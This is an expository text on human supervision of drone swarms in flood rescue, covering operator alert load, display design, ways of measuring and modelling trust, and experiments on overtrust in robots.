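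| Alerts per hour | Share of time spent checking | Mean time to an answer | Answers that take over 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute | 5% |
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes | 37% |
| 108 | 90% | 5 minutes | 55% |
| 120 | 100% | Never settles | Eventually almost all |

The last column uses the 3-minute limit worked out earlier for four drones that hover while they wait for the operator to tell them which district to search. At 60 alerts an hour, the operator nearly always answers in time. At 108, more than half the answers come too late, so the drones would usually have done better to choose for themselves. At 120, the operator can never catch up after a slow check, and the queue tends to keep growing.

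An average of 3 minutes is not good enough either, since over a third of the answers would still be late. To keep late answers below 10%, the operator should receive no more than about 73 alerts an hour. If each drone produces three an hour, the operator can handle 24 drones. If rain blurs the thermal images and the extra false detections double the alerts, the limit drops to 12. On this measure, the fan-out can halve mid-mission while the swarm stays the same size.

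The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the operator does nothing else and ignores the time needed to get back into a task after an interruption. Adding the 7 seconds mentioned earlier to each check cuts the maximum to 97 checks an hour, so even 100 alerts an hour would produce a queue that keeps growing. Alerts from a swarm are also likely to come in bursts, because neighbouring drones fly through the same rain or detect the same warm roof.

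The software can reduce the load by combining alerts about the same place and removing questions that the drones have already resolved. It can also rank an alert about a possible person in the water above a question about streets. If a second person helps answer a single queue of 108 alerts an hour, the mean time to an answer falls from 5 minutes to about 38 seconds.

A team can use a rehearsal to find how many drones one operator can supervise. It should record when each alert arrives and when the operator answers it, add drones two at a time, and stop when too many answers come late. It can also ask the operator to rate their workload from 1 to 7 every ten minutes, which takes a few seconds. A missed rating is also useful, since it may mean the operator is too busy to reply.

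### Single drones or group summaries

A map with 20 moving symbols takes effort to read, and a map with 200 may be useless. The alternative is to summarise the swarm, for example with a heat map, in which colour shows how many drones are in each area. Divband Soorati and colleagues showed 100 people two 35-second videos of a swarm of 50 drones, one with a dot for each drone and one with a heat map. They then asked which display people would prefer in different situations:

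| Situation | Single drones | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| A larger swarm | 21 | 79 |
| Time is critical | 28 | 72 |
| Seeing movement and coverage | 31 | 69 |
| Finding errors in the swarm | 74 | 26 |

The participants also rated the heat map as easier to use, but they only watched videos and did not have to find anything or give any commands. They appear to have seen the single drones first, so some may have preferred the heat map because they understood the scene better the second time.

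In *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), each participant did have to make decisions, helping four groups of 200 simulated drones to choose the best of several sites. One display showed every drone. The other showed each group as a rectangle with four parts, each of which grew brighter as more drones entered one state: exploring, favouring a site, committed to a site or moving there. Roundtree and colleagues concluded that the summary display improved overall performance and reduced the effect of differences in operators' ability, but the value of the chosen sites did not differ significantly. The comparison also combined separate experiments at two universities, with 28 people analysed for each display, so differences between the participants could have affected the results.

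For the flooded town, a reasonable default would be one symbol for each group, showing its task, the number of drones and the lowest battery level. Tapping the symbol would show the individual drones. A drone that stops reporting or leaves its group should appear separately without a tap, because a summary can easily hide it. For example, one drone with a fogged camera changes the average for a group of five very little.

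The OFFSET display worked similarly. It gave all the robots on one task a common colour. The operator could point at a robot to see its battery level, radio link and current task, and could hide whole categories of objects.

A heat map also needs a clear label. In Divband Soorati and colleagues' videos, a bright patch over the church would mean that many drones were there at that moment, but a tired operator could easily think that drones had already searched the churchyard.

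### Image quality and bandwidth

Good images help the operator recognise people, but they take longer to send and to study. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues tested this trade-off with 120 people online in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023). Each participant directed simulated drones over a park and decided whether the images showed a casualty. Half the trials had 8 targets and half had 12, with 8 minutes for each. All participants received low-quality images. One group could also request a better image, but had to wait for a spare drone to fly out, take it and return.

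| | Low quality only | Better image on request |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct | 73% | 87% |
| Casualties dismissed as something else | 83 | 49 |
| Mean workload rating | 4.1 | 4.8 |

The group with the extra option requested a better image 47% of the time. They were more accurate and trusted the swarm more, but they classified 9% fewer images and reported a higher workload.

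Abioye and colleagues describe the two groups' performance as similar, but that depends on their scoring, which gave speed twice the weight of accuracy. A rescue service would probably object to missing 34 more casualties in order to classify 64 more images. False alarms are also harmful if rescue boats are scarce, and better images reduced those too.

This group missed 49 casualties, 31 of them after the participant had requested and seen a better image. Participants probably made these requests mainly for the hardest images.

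Having 12 targets instead of 8 made no significant difference to workload, trust or how well people thought they had done. A larger number might still overload operators. People classified only about 43 images an hour, partly because the drones had to find the targets first, so the queue may never have become long.

Each drone could send a small image first and keep the full one on board until somebody asks for it. If a small image takes 50 kilobytes and a full one 5 megabytes, the link can carry 100 small images in the time it takes to send a full one. The OFFSET team tried live video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots kept losing contact.

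### Showing what the swarm does not know

A map can make old or doubtful information look certain. A drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 240 metres in half a minute, so if its position reports are as late as those in the OFFSET trial, the map could show it several streets from its actual position. The display could draw a circle around the last reported position that grows until the next report arrives.

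The same applies to streets the drones have searched. Divband Soorati and colleagues' confidence map, described earlier, fades over time, but one colour cannot show both how long ago a drone flew over a street and how well it could see. A drone that crossed Mill Street two minutes ago in heavy rain may have missed people whom a drone flying in clear air an hour earlier would have seen. The display should therefore show the time of the last search and the quality of the view separately.

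It is unclear how much information about uncertainty an operator can use under pressure. In the OFFSET trial, the software did not need to display its confidence because the robots read printed codes. Adams and colleagues thought that displaying confidence might raise workload, but they could not test this there. A cautious design would show uncertainty only where it affects a decision, such as when the operator is about to mark a street as clear. A few labels, such as "clear view" and "view blocked by trees", are quicker to read than percentages, and the operator can see from them what to do about the doubt.

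### Alerts that an operator can act on

Messages are easy to miss. Ahlskog and colleagues tested a prototype display with ten people from the police, sea rescue and other Swedish services, all of whom had worked with single drones in searches. Each participant supervised two simulated searches of about ten minutes. The researchers froze the screen without warning and asked them what was happening. Overall, 54% of the answers were correct, but only 20% were correct when the question was about the latest message.

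Participants complained about too many messages. They wanted the display to filter them and keep the important ones in one place. One asked for warnings to stay on the screen until dismissed, perhaps in a scrollable list. Some also wanted sounds. Participants were frustrated that the prototype gave them hardly any ways to respond to a warning except an emergency landing or ending the mission. When a battery ran low, one participant wanted to choose between sending the drone home and landing it at once. Another wanted to stop a drone over a possible sighting.

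This probably helps explain why some of them put the limit at four or five drones. They were new to the system, and it sent them warnings and video from individual drones. The OFFSET operators had years of practice, called plays for whole groups and did not have to watch video.

In one of the two searches, the map also showed a heat map of where a lost person was most likely to be, based on how far from their last known position people had been found in past cases. People liked it and reported slightly less workload, but some found it hard to concentrate on when drones were failing. It significantly improved the answers to only one of 12 questions about trust, which could easily be chance.

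*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes a tablet display that gave participants more ways to respond to alerts. Thirty-one people, mostly students, used it to guide 20 simulated robots to a target in an area 120 metres square. Messages warned of hazards that would disable any robot that entered them. Participants could tap squares on the map to close them, and swipe to push nearby robots away or free trapped ones. Each person did six 5-minute tasks.

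At least one robot ended within 12 metres of the target in 98% of the tasks, and half the robots that were still working did so in 85%. (The abstract gives a figure of nearly 67% for half the robots, but that is the result for the position of the swarm's centre.) The type of hazard made a clear difference:

| Hazard | Typical number of robots lost, out of 20 | Typical distance of the swarm's centre from the target |
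|---|---|---|
| Appearing here and there, like falling trees | 3.5 | 5.8 m |
| Spreading from one point, like a fire | 4.5 | 16.7 m |
| Moving around | 7 | 6.0 m |

Wattearachchi and colleagues did not compare their display with another, so we can't tell how much of this success was due to its design. The losses from moving hazards suggest a weakness, though. The messages gave grid coordinates, and participants had to find and tap the right squares themselves, by which time the hazard might have moved. If the software already has a hazard's location, it should draw the area on the map and let the operator confirm or change it with one tap.

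For the flooded town, the team could sort alerts by what the operator has to do:

| Event | How the operator hears of it | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Possible person in the water | Sound, with the image at the top of the queue | A second person gets the alert after 30 seconds, and the drone stays while its battery allows |
| Four drones ask which district to search | The group and both districts light up on the map | The drones choose at the time limit, and the choice goes into the log |
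| A drone loses contact | Its symbol changes and shows the time of the last report | The drone follows its instructions for a lost link |
| A drone goes home for a new battery | An entry in the log, without a sound | Nothing, because no answer is needed |

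## How operators come to trust a swarm, and how to measure it

A log of the alerts in the flooded town would show how often the operator went along with the swarm, but not how much they trusted it. Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to ask operators about it, or infer it from what operators do and how their bodies react. Each method misses something, and the methods often give different results.

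### Asking operators how far they trust the swarm

Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust, according to Hussein and Abbass. Many of them cover how well an automated system performs, how it works and what it is for. In Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues' *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the swarm was reliable, kept to stable principles, and had their best interests in mind. The last item is an odd one to ask about robots, and two people who both answer 3 may mean different things.

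A questionnaire after the mission gives a single trust score for the whole mission. An operator who trusted the drones for 40 minutes and then stopped trusting them when they flew past a family on a roof may give the same score as one who had mild doubts throughout. Scores are also hard to compare between people. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking which of two swarms a person would rather rely on, but a preference does not show whether the person trusts either swarm too much.

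Asking operators to report their trust during a mission can capture how it changes. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues had 20 people supervise a simulated swarm and prompted them every 30 seconds to rate their trust on a slider from −10 (strong distrust) to +10 (strong trust). In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) asked people to report each rise or fall in their trust, and paused the simulation if 45 seconds went by without a report. A real flood response can't be paused, and prompts every 30 to 45 seconds would add 80 to 120 interruptions an hour. The operator in the earlier example could handle only about 73 alerts an hour in good time.

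In *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*, Li (2019) reanalysed the slider data and also found that people's reported trust lagged about 10 seconds behind events on the screen.

### Reading trust from behaviour and the body

Watching how operators behave does not interrupt them, but it measures reliance, and people rely on machines for reasons other than trust. In an experiment that Hussein and Abbass cite, people followed a robot's directions in an emergency evacuation even when the robot took them on a roundabout route to the exit.

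Nam and colleagues found a similar gap. In one part of their experiment, software recommended switching between manual steering and an automatic search whenever the swarm was finding few targets. Participants followed 99% of these recommendations, but their average trust rating was only 4.0 on the scale from −10 to +10. The 99% figure may overstate their trust because the software would have made the switch itself if they had let a 10-second countdown run out.

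Participants reported less trust when they switched modes themselves (1.9) than when the software switched for them (4.0). However, people who switched more often did not report less trust overall. A switch may therefore reflect the operator's trust at that moment, but the number of switches is a poor way to compare trust between operators.

Commands are also an ambiguous sign of trust. An operator who moves four drones to the care home may trust them completely and be responding to a phone call. Nam and colleagues tried to separate corrections of the swarm from moves to a new area by the length of the line that participants drew to give a new heading. They treated short lines as corrections and long ones as moves. Under manual control, average trust was 4.8 during corrections and 5.1 the rest of the time. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated every sixtieth of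 a second as a separate observation. With more than a million observations, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant.

Body signals could measure trust continuously, without asking the operator any questions. *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (2018) estimated trust from brain activity and the skin's electrical response. But the same kinds of signal also change for other reasons. *Using Physiological Information to Classify Task Difficulty in Human-Swarm Interaction* (2021) used them to tell how hard a task was, and in the OFFSET trial, stress registered as physical effort. An operator's racing heart might come from distrust of the drones, too many alerts, or carrying a heavy box of batteries.

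People's movements may also indicate how much they trust robots. The University of Bristol's *Synchronised movement between robots and humans builds trust, study finds* reports that people who trusted a pair of wheeled robots less also mirrored the robots' movements less. The link appeared when the robot was within two metres, so this measure might help with a crew working beside ground robots but would not help with an operator whose drones are far away.

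### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose the swarm recommends marking 100 streets as clear, and 80 of the recommendations are right. The operator accepts 95% of the right ones and rejects 20% of the wrong ones:

| | Swarm right (80) | Swarm wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 76 correct acceptances | 16 wrong acceptances |
| Operator rejects | 4 wrong rejections | 4 correct rejections |

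The operator decides correctly 76 + 4 = 80 times. Someone who accepted everything without looking would also have been right 80 times.

The acceptance rate, 92%, hides this. An operator could also accept 92 recommendations by taking all 80 right ones and 12 wrong ones, which makes 88 correct decisions. Or they could take 72 right ones and all 20 wrong ones, which makes only 72. A team therefore needs two figures: the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, a, and the share of wrong ones that they reject, r. If a share p of the recommendations is right, the operator makes more correct decisions than someone who accepts everything when

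**(1 − p)r > p(1 − a).**

If 80% of the swarm's recommendations are correct (p = 0.80) and the operator accepts 95% of the correct ones (a = 0.95), the operator wrongly rejects an average of 4 out of every 100 recommendations. To do better than accepting everything, they have to catch more than 20% of the 20 errors. If the swarm improves to p = 0.95, they wrongly reject an average of 4.75 and have to catch more than 95% of the 5 errors.

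This comparison counts all mistakes equally, which a rescue service would not do. If the operator wrongly rejects a "clear" report, a drone flies down the street again, but if they wrongly accept one, somebody may be left in an attic as the water rises. Most rescuers would accept the four needless flights that the operator in the table caused in order to catch four false "clear" reports.

### How reliability changes trust and reliance

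A more reliable swarm should gain more trust, and that trust should lead people to rely on it more, but earlier experiments disagreed about whether trust links reliability to reliance. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass tested this link with 32 people who supervised a simulated swarm of drones. The swarm recommended whether to collect each possible target, and the researchers varied how often its recommendations were right.

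They then used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of reliability on reliance into a part that goes through trust and a part that does not. If m is the change in trust when reliability rises, and n is the change in reliance that goes with a change in trust while reliability stays the same, the part through trust is m × n. The analysis compared each person with themselves at different levels of reliability, so it mattered little if some people gave higher ratings than others.

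Trust accounted for a significant part of the effect of a swarm's reliability on how much people relied on it. Hussein and colleagues conclude that trust helps to predict reliance and is more than a by-product of working with a swarm. Their evidence that reliability affects trust is stronger than their evidence that trust affects reliance, because they controlled reliability but only observed trust. Something else, such as growing practice at the task, could have raised both trust and reliance.

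Higher reliability led to more correct acceptances but fewer correct rejections, apparently because people who got used to good advice were less likely to catch bad advice. Reliability had no significant effect on response time, so fast answers are not a good sign of trust.

A more reliable swarm can still leave fewer errors uncaught, even if its operator catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the swarm improves from 80 correct recommendations in 100 to 95, and the operator therefore catches only 10% of the wrong ones instead of 20%. The operator now misses an average of 4.5 errors per 100 recommendations instead of 16. But when an error does occur, the operator is more likely to miss it, which matters most when the remaining errors are serious.

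A rescue team can measure correct rejections in an exercise, where it knows which streets have volunteers hiding in them. It should divide the number of correct rejections by the number of wrong recommendations, because a better swarm makes fewer wrong recommendations for the operator to reject. The team also needs a lot of data. If the operator catches 4 errors out of 20, their long-run rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%.

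Planting many more errors in one exercise would narrow that range, but operators who keep finding errors will probably check more carefully than usual. Planting a few errors in each of many exercises would give a more realistic figure.

The team can also ask the operator to predict how many of the swarm's next 20 recommendations will be right. If the operator says 19 and the swarm usually gets 16 right, the operator probably trusts it too much. This question leaves out part of what trust means, but the answer can be compared directly with the swarm's record, unlike a rating from 1 to 5.

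### What people judge a swarm by

In Nam and colleagues' experiment, 32 simulated robots searched an area 200 metres square for 100 hidden targets. Each participant did three 5-minute searches under each kind of control:

| | Manual steering | Mixed control | Automatic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of targets found | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Mean trust during the search (−10 to +10) | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
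| Correlation of trust with current performance | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that trust and performance rose and fell together, and 0 would mean no such relation, so trust hardly followed how well the search was going. Nam, Walker and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment with manual steering (*Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2017) that trust was more closely related to the swarm's physical features, such as how well the robots' headings lined up and how far apart they were. The researchers' explanation is that people cannot easily see how well a swarm is performing.

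In the table's averages, however, people most trusted the kind of control under which the swarm found the most targets, and least trusted the kind under which it found the fewest. Performance may affect trust over a whole search even if it does not do so from one minute to the next. But participants also had the most control where the swarm did best, and Nam and colleagues think that people disliked being shut out of the decisions. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

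Workload may also have played a part. Under mixed control, the correlation between trust and performance was 0.27 while the automatic search was running and 0.12 (not significant) while people were steering. People may have had more time to look at the results when they had less to do.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (Abu-Aisheh, Suneesh and colleagues, 2025), a University of Bristol study, suggests the opposite. In 20 trials, newcomers used an automated cloakroom staffed by a swarm that moved either in a neat grid or in a looser, adaptive way. Questionnaires and eye-tracking indicated that performance and reliability drove trust and that motion did not, although motion did affect how predictable the robots seemed. The researchers kept performance the same for both kinds of motion, so the study tests the effect of motion more directly than that of performance.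 With so few trials, it could also have missed a modest effect.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A cloakroom customer knows whether they got their coat back. A person searching for hidden targets can see how many the swarm has found, but not how many it has missed or whether another swarm would have done better. They may judge the swarm by its appearance instead, which is somewhat reasonable because robots that spread out tend to cover more ground.

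The flooded town is more like the search than the cloakroom, because a street looks empty on the screen whether nobody is there or the drones have missed someone. The operator may well judge the drones partly by how orderly their flight looks. A rescue team that relied on a cloakroom study could easily become too confident that its operators will judge by results.

A swarm's behaviour can affect people's impressions of it even when they can see the result. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, had 90 people watch ten simulated robots find a target area and gather inside it. The researchers varied the robots' speed, their spacing, and how long a robot kept sharing the target's location before going there itself. This produced 125 different teams, and each person rated 15 of them. People rated teams as friendlier when the robots shared the location for longer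 and as more competent when the robots kept further apart, while speed affected neither rating.

The observers' preferences between teams followed these impressions much more closely than the time the robots took. On a common scale, the effect was 0.92 for perceived competence, 0.74 for friendliness and 0.12 for finishing quickly. But a team may have seemed competent partly because it finished quickly, in which case some of the effect attributed to competence was due to speed. Each person also gave all three ratings one after another, so a general liking for a team could have raised them all. And people can prefer a team without trusting it, especially when nothing is at stake.

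### Whether people notice failing robots

An operator can adjust their trust in a failing swarm only if they notice it is failing. In one online study, volunteers watched 21 simulated swarms for 30 seconds each, and the share of degraded robots varied from swarm to swarm. The volunteers had to spot the degradation, estimate how much of the swarm it affected and say how sure they were. The share of degraded robots affected all three, but the researchers did not find that the task got steadily easier as that share increased.

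People seem to get better at judging a swarm with time. In *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), people judged whether faulty robots were affecting a swarm over a series of tasks. They were right 55% of the time in the first scenario, little better than chance, and 96% and 89% in the next two. At the start they had hardly any normal behaviour to compare with, and the same would be true of an operator who takes over a swarm mid-mission.

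Hamdan and colleagues told people that robots in a swarm had degraded and studied how this affected their trust. Twenty-three people each supervised a swarm of 256 simulated robots in six 3-minute searches, earning 10 cents for every target the swarm found. One minute into each search, between 5% and 50% of the robots degraded, and participants saw a notice of this in a panel on the screen. They could then change the swarm's heading once, at any time.

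| Share of robots degraded | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trustworthiness rating (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.36 | 3.27 | 3.41 | 3.12 | 3.09 |
| Mean wait before changing the heading (seconds) | 33 | 19 | 25 | 26 | 29 | 14 |

Neither the ratings nor the waiting times differed significantly. But the ratings drifted downwards, and the pandemic had stopped the experiment at 23 people, too few to detect effects of that size reliably. The result is therefore only weak evidence that damage leaves trust unchanged.

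The ratings were also uncorrelated with how long people waited (r = −0.01), which seems to contradict Hussein and colleagues' finding that trust predicts reliance. The results probably differ because waiting is a poor measure of reliance. A participant who waited may have trusted the swarm, may have been letting it settle, or may not have known what to do. Accepting or rejecting a recommendation is much easier to interpret.

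A later online study, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024), did find that people were less willing to rely on swarms with more degraded robots, even after adjusting for the number of targets each swarm found. People also thought these swarms were worse at holding together, avoiding obstacles, exploring and finding targets. Capiola and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, meaning that a fault in some parts lowers people's trust in the whole.

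Visible damage can lower people's trust in a swarm even when it performs well. In one of the group's experiments, the swarms with the most degraded robots found the most targets, but people were least willing to rely on them. An operator in the flooded town who sees three drones drifting might abandon the 17 that are searching well. An operator who judges by appearance might also put too much trust in a drone that looks healthy but has a fogged camera.

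### Estimating trust second by second

Asking operators about their trust interrupts them, and single actions are ambiguous, so some researchers combine many small signs into a running estimate of trust. In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) gave a learning program the swarm's physical features and the operator's commands, and it learned from each person's record which situations went with high or low trust. Its predictions were up to 39.6% more accurate than those of an earlier model for single robots. The comparison was somewhat unfair because, as Li points out, the earlier model also used reports of whether trust had just risen or fallen, which Nam's data did not include.

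Li's own model is a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a prediction with noisy measurements. It updates its estimate of trust, x, once a second:

1. **Predict.** The model starts from its last estimate and adjusts it for what just happened to the controls: **x′ = x + Bu**. Here u counts short corrections and mode switches, and B is how much each one usually changes this person's trust.
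2. **Correct.** The model compares the prediction with what the display showed some seconds earlier: **x = x′ + K(z − Cx′)**. Here z records whether the swarm was spreading out, lining up and finding targets, C translates trust into the readings the model expects, and K sets how much the difference counts.

Suppose the last trust estimate was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operator makes a correction that usually goes with a drop of 0.05. The prediction is then 0.65. For simplicity, suppose the display directly indicates a trust of 0.75. If K is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.65 + 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.65) = 0.67.

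In *A Kalman estimation model of human trust in supervisory control*, Li, Lewis and Sycara (2020) fitted a separate model for each of Nam's 20 participants and each kind of control. They fitted each model to two of the three searches and tested it on the last one. The typical error was 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for Nam and colleagues' method. An error of 0.10 equals 2 points on the slider from −10 to +10.

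The model also starts with each person's average trust from the first two searches. Li compared it with two other models, but not with the simple guess that people will keep reporting their own average, so it is unclear how much the filter adds. A rescue team would also have to collect 10 minutes of trust reports from every operator before it could use the model.

### Trust that rises and falls at different speeds

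Operators may lose trust quickly after a failure and regain it slowly, which a model with one fixed response to performance cannot represent. Williams and colleagues therefore used

**T[k+1] = A·T[k] + B·P[k] + G**

with one set of values for A, B and G when the swarm is doing well and another when it is doing badly. T[k] is trust at step k, from 0% to 100%. A is the share of it that carries over to the next step, B is how strongly performance changes it, and G is a constant push. Extra rules stop trust from going below 0% or above 100%.

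P[k] is the recent rate of finding survivors minus half the average rate so far, so the swarm counts as doing badly only when its recent rate falls below half its own average. The time window for the recent rate was also fitted to the data, and was 90 or 120 seconds for the groups described below.

Williams and colleagues tested the model with 51 people. Each supervised a ring of simulated robots that searched for 30 survivors along a set path through a 50-kilometre by 50-kilometre square. Participants chose the size of the ring, which moved faster when wide but detected survivors better when narrow. They also solved subtraction problems and reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The researchers fitted the model to one session and tested it on another.

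They then sorted people into three groups by their two values of A:

| Group | Share of people | A, doing badly | A, doing well | B, doing badly | B, doing well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59% | 0.998 | 0.997 | 24.2 | 8.88 |
| Pessimistic | 33% | 0.988 | 0.997 | −2.72 | −4.78 |
| Optimistic | 8% | 0.996 | 0.971 | 202 | 114 |

The shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49, so two participants seem to be missing. The optimistic group is too small to draw many conclusions from.

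In the ambivalent group, B is nearly three times as large when the swarm is doing badly as when it is doing well. A period of poor performance therefore lowers trust more than an equally good period raises it, which supports using separate values of B for the two cases.

The pessimistic group gets its name from A. The further A is below 1, the faster trust moves towards a resting level. In this group, trust closes 1.2% of the gap to that level at each step when the swarm is doing badly, but only 0.3% when it is doing well. Williams and colleagues describe this group's trust as quick to lose and slow to gain.

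The negative values of B do not fit that description. Taken literally, they mean that better performance lowers trust. When the swarm does badly, P is also negative, so B times P is positive and raises trust. The level at which trust settles is also surprisingly high. If P is close to zero, trust settles where T = A·T + G, or at G/(1 − A). The fitted G for poor performance is 0.932, so this level is 0.932/0.012, or about 78%. In the model, a "pessimistic" operator with trust at 60% would gain trust while the swarm was failing.

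It seems unlikely that a third of people really react like this. B was not used to form the groups, and its values for the pessimistic group are small compared with the others and have no error margins, so they could be noise around zero. They could also result from the course of the search, since survivors may become harder to find over time, which lowers P, while people's trust keeps growing with the total number found. An experiment could check this by giving people good and bad spells in random order and fitting the model again.

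The largest prediction errors were smaller with a model for each group than with one model for everybody. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, they were also smaller than with a model for each person, probably because the personal models had fitted quirks of a single session. But the researchers tested the models on the same people whose data they had used to form the groups. For a new operator, the software would first have to work out which group they belong to.

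Williams and colleagues want to use such estimates to adjust the robots' behavior. If the software put an operator in the pessimistic group and estimated their trust at 60%, it would raise that estimate during a run of failures, even though the operator may be about to take over.

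## Correcting too much or too little trust

An estimate of an operator's trust becomes useful when a team can compare it with how well the swarm performs. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) compares a robot's chance of success at a task with the operator's estimate of that chance. By this measure, the operator in the earlier example, who expected 19 right recommendations out of 20 when the swarm usually gets 16 right, was 15 percentage points too trusting.

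The team cannot keep asking for that estimate during a flood, so it has to look for signs of overtrust and undertrust in the operator's actions.

### Signs in the mission log

| Log entry | Possible error | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator marked a street clear without opening the images, and a boat crew later found someone there | Overtrust | A long queue of alerts |
| A drone circled one roof for ten minutes and the operator did not step in | Overtrust | No alert appeared, or the link was down |
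| The operator took over four drones and flew them along nearly the route they had already planned | Undertrust | A phone report that the operator wanted to check |
| The operator recalled a group that was searching well, leaving half its streets unsearched | Undertrust | Bad weather, or a helicopter on its way |

The last column matters because a log records reliance but not trust, and a hurried operator may accept a recommendation they doubt. The software could offer a few buttons for giving a reason whenever the operator takes over or recalls a group.

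Overtrust is harder to find than undertrust because a wrong "clear" looks the same in the log as a right one until somebody learns whether anyone was in the street. To check for overtrust, a team can send a second drone or a boat to a random sample of the cleared streets, perhaps one in 20. To check for undertrust, the software can save the route the drones had planned before each takeover, so the team can later judge whether the operator improved on it.

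An operator can trust some drones too much and others too little in the same mission. Telling the operator to trust the whole swarm more, or less, would correct one error and worsen the other. A good remedy helps the operator tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

### The staged fire and later experiments

The best-known demonstration of overtrust in robots is an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, published as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each of 26 volunteers to a conference room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, all 26 followed the robot's directions towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

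The researchers also ran smaller trials with other kinds of failure. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports 42 volunteers in total, mostly college students. Some had seen the robot enter the wrong room and circle twice, and an experimenter had told others that it had broken down. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

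Robinette and colleagues suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. They also considered less alarming explanations, listed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that people in danger may shift responsibility for the decision onto the robot. This might explain why people in the group's earlier virtual experiments, where nothing could hurt them, did not follow a faulty robot.

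A later experiment with real robots had a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people. About 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. However, following a robot that works is not overtrust, and this figure does not measure how many people would follow a robot they had just seen fail. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier real evacuation in virtual reality and found that exit choice, evacuation time and trust closely matched those in the real building.

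Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to an operator's job in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people saw a quick series of images marked as showing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. After they answered, a robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and they could change their answer. The robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

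When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had changed the same share of answers at random, only about 46% would have been right, so they still used some judgement. Those who changed their answers had been less sure of them. Nobody learned during the task which answers were right. The operator in the flooded town may likewise not find out for hours that a person was missed.

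Some evidence points in the other direction. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decisions, participants often doubted that a machine could judge right and wrong, and none reported following its advice blindly. But people may not notice how much advice sways them, and they can probably doubt a robot's moral judgment more easily than its reading of an image.

The evidence for overtrust is also less independent than the number of experiments suggests, because Alan Wagner co-wrote the staged-fire paper, the 2023 evacuation study and the image experiment. He argues in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that people in an emergency are often tense and pliable and react to a robot without considering how well it performs, so results from a calm laboratory may not carry over to emergencies. His own results may likewise not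 carry over to trained operators, since none of these experiments had one person supervising a swarm.

### Transparency the operator can check

Transparency means showing the operator what the swarm is doing, why, and how certain its conclusions are. If the screen shows why the drones recommend marking a street as clear, the operator can notice when the reason is poor.

An experiment with 32 people varied the reliability and transparency of a simulated swarm. Higher trust went with more reliance on the swarm and faster answers, whether the trust came from reliability or transparency. But trust based on reliability went with fewer correct rejections, while trust based on transparency went with more. These are correlations from a small group, but it is plausible that seeing the swarm's reasons helps because operators can check them.

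In the earlier example of 100 recommendations, the operator accepted 76 of the 80 right ones and rejected 4 of the 20 wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions. Suppose better information lets the operator reject 12 of the wrong ones (60%) while still accepting 76 right ones. The operator would then make 76 + 12 = 88 correct decisions, and the number of wrongly cleared streets would fall from 16 to 8. The 60% is invented, so a team would have to measure its own rate.

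Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, ran a simulated evacuation on a computer screen. A robot first led people on a pointless detour. When the emergency began, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. The researchers varied its message, with about 60 people for each version:

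| Robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| The same, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The same, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| The same, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

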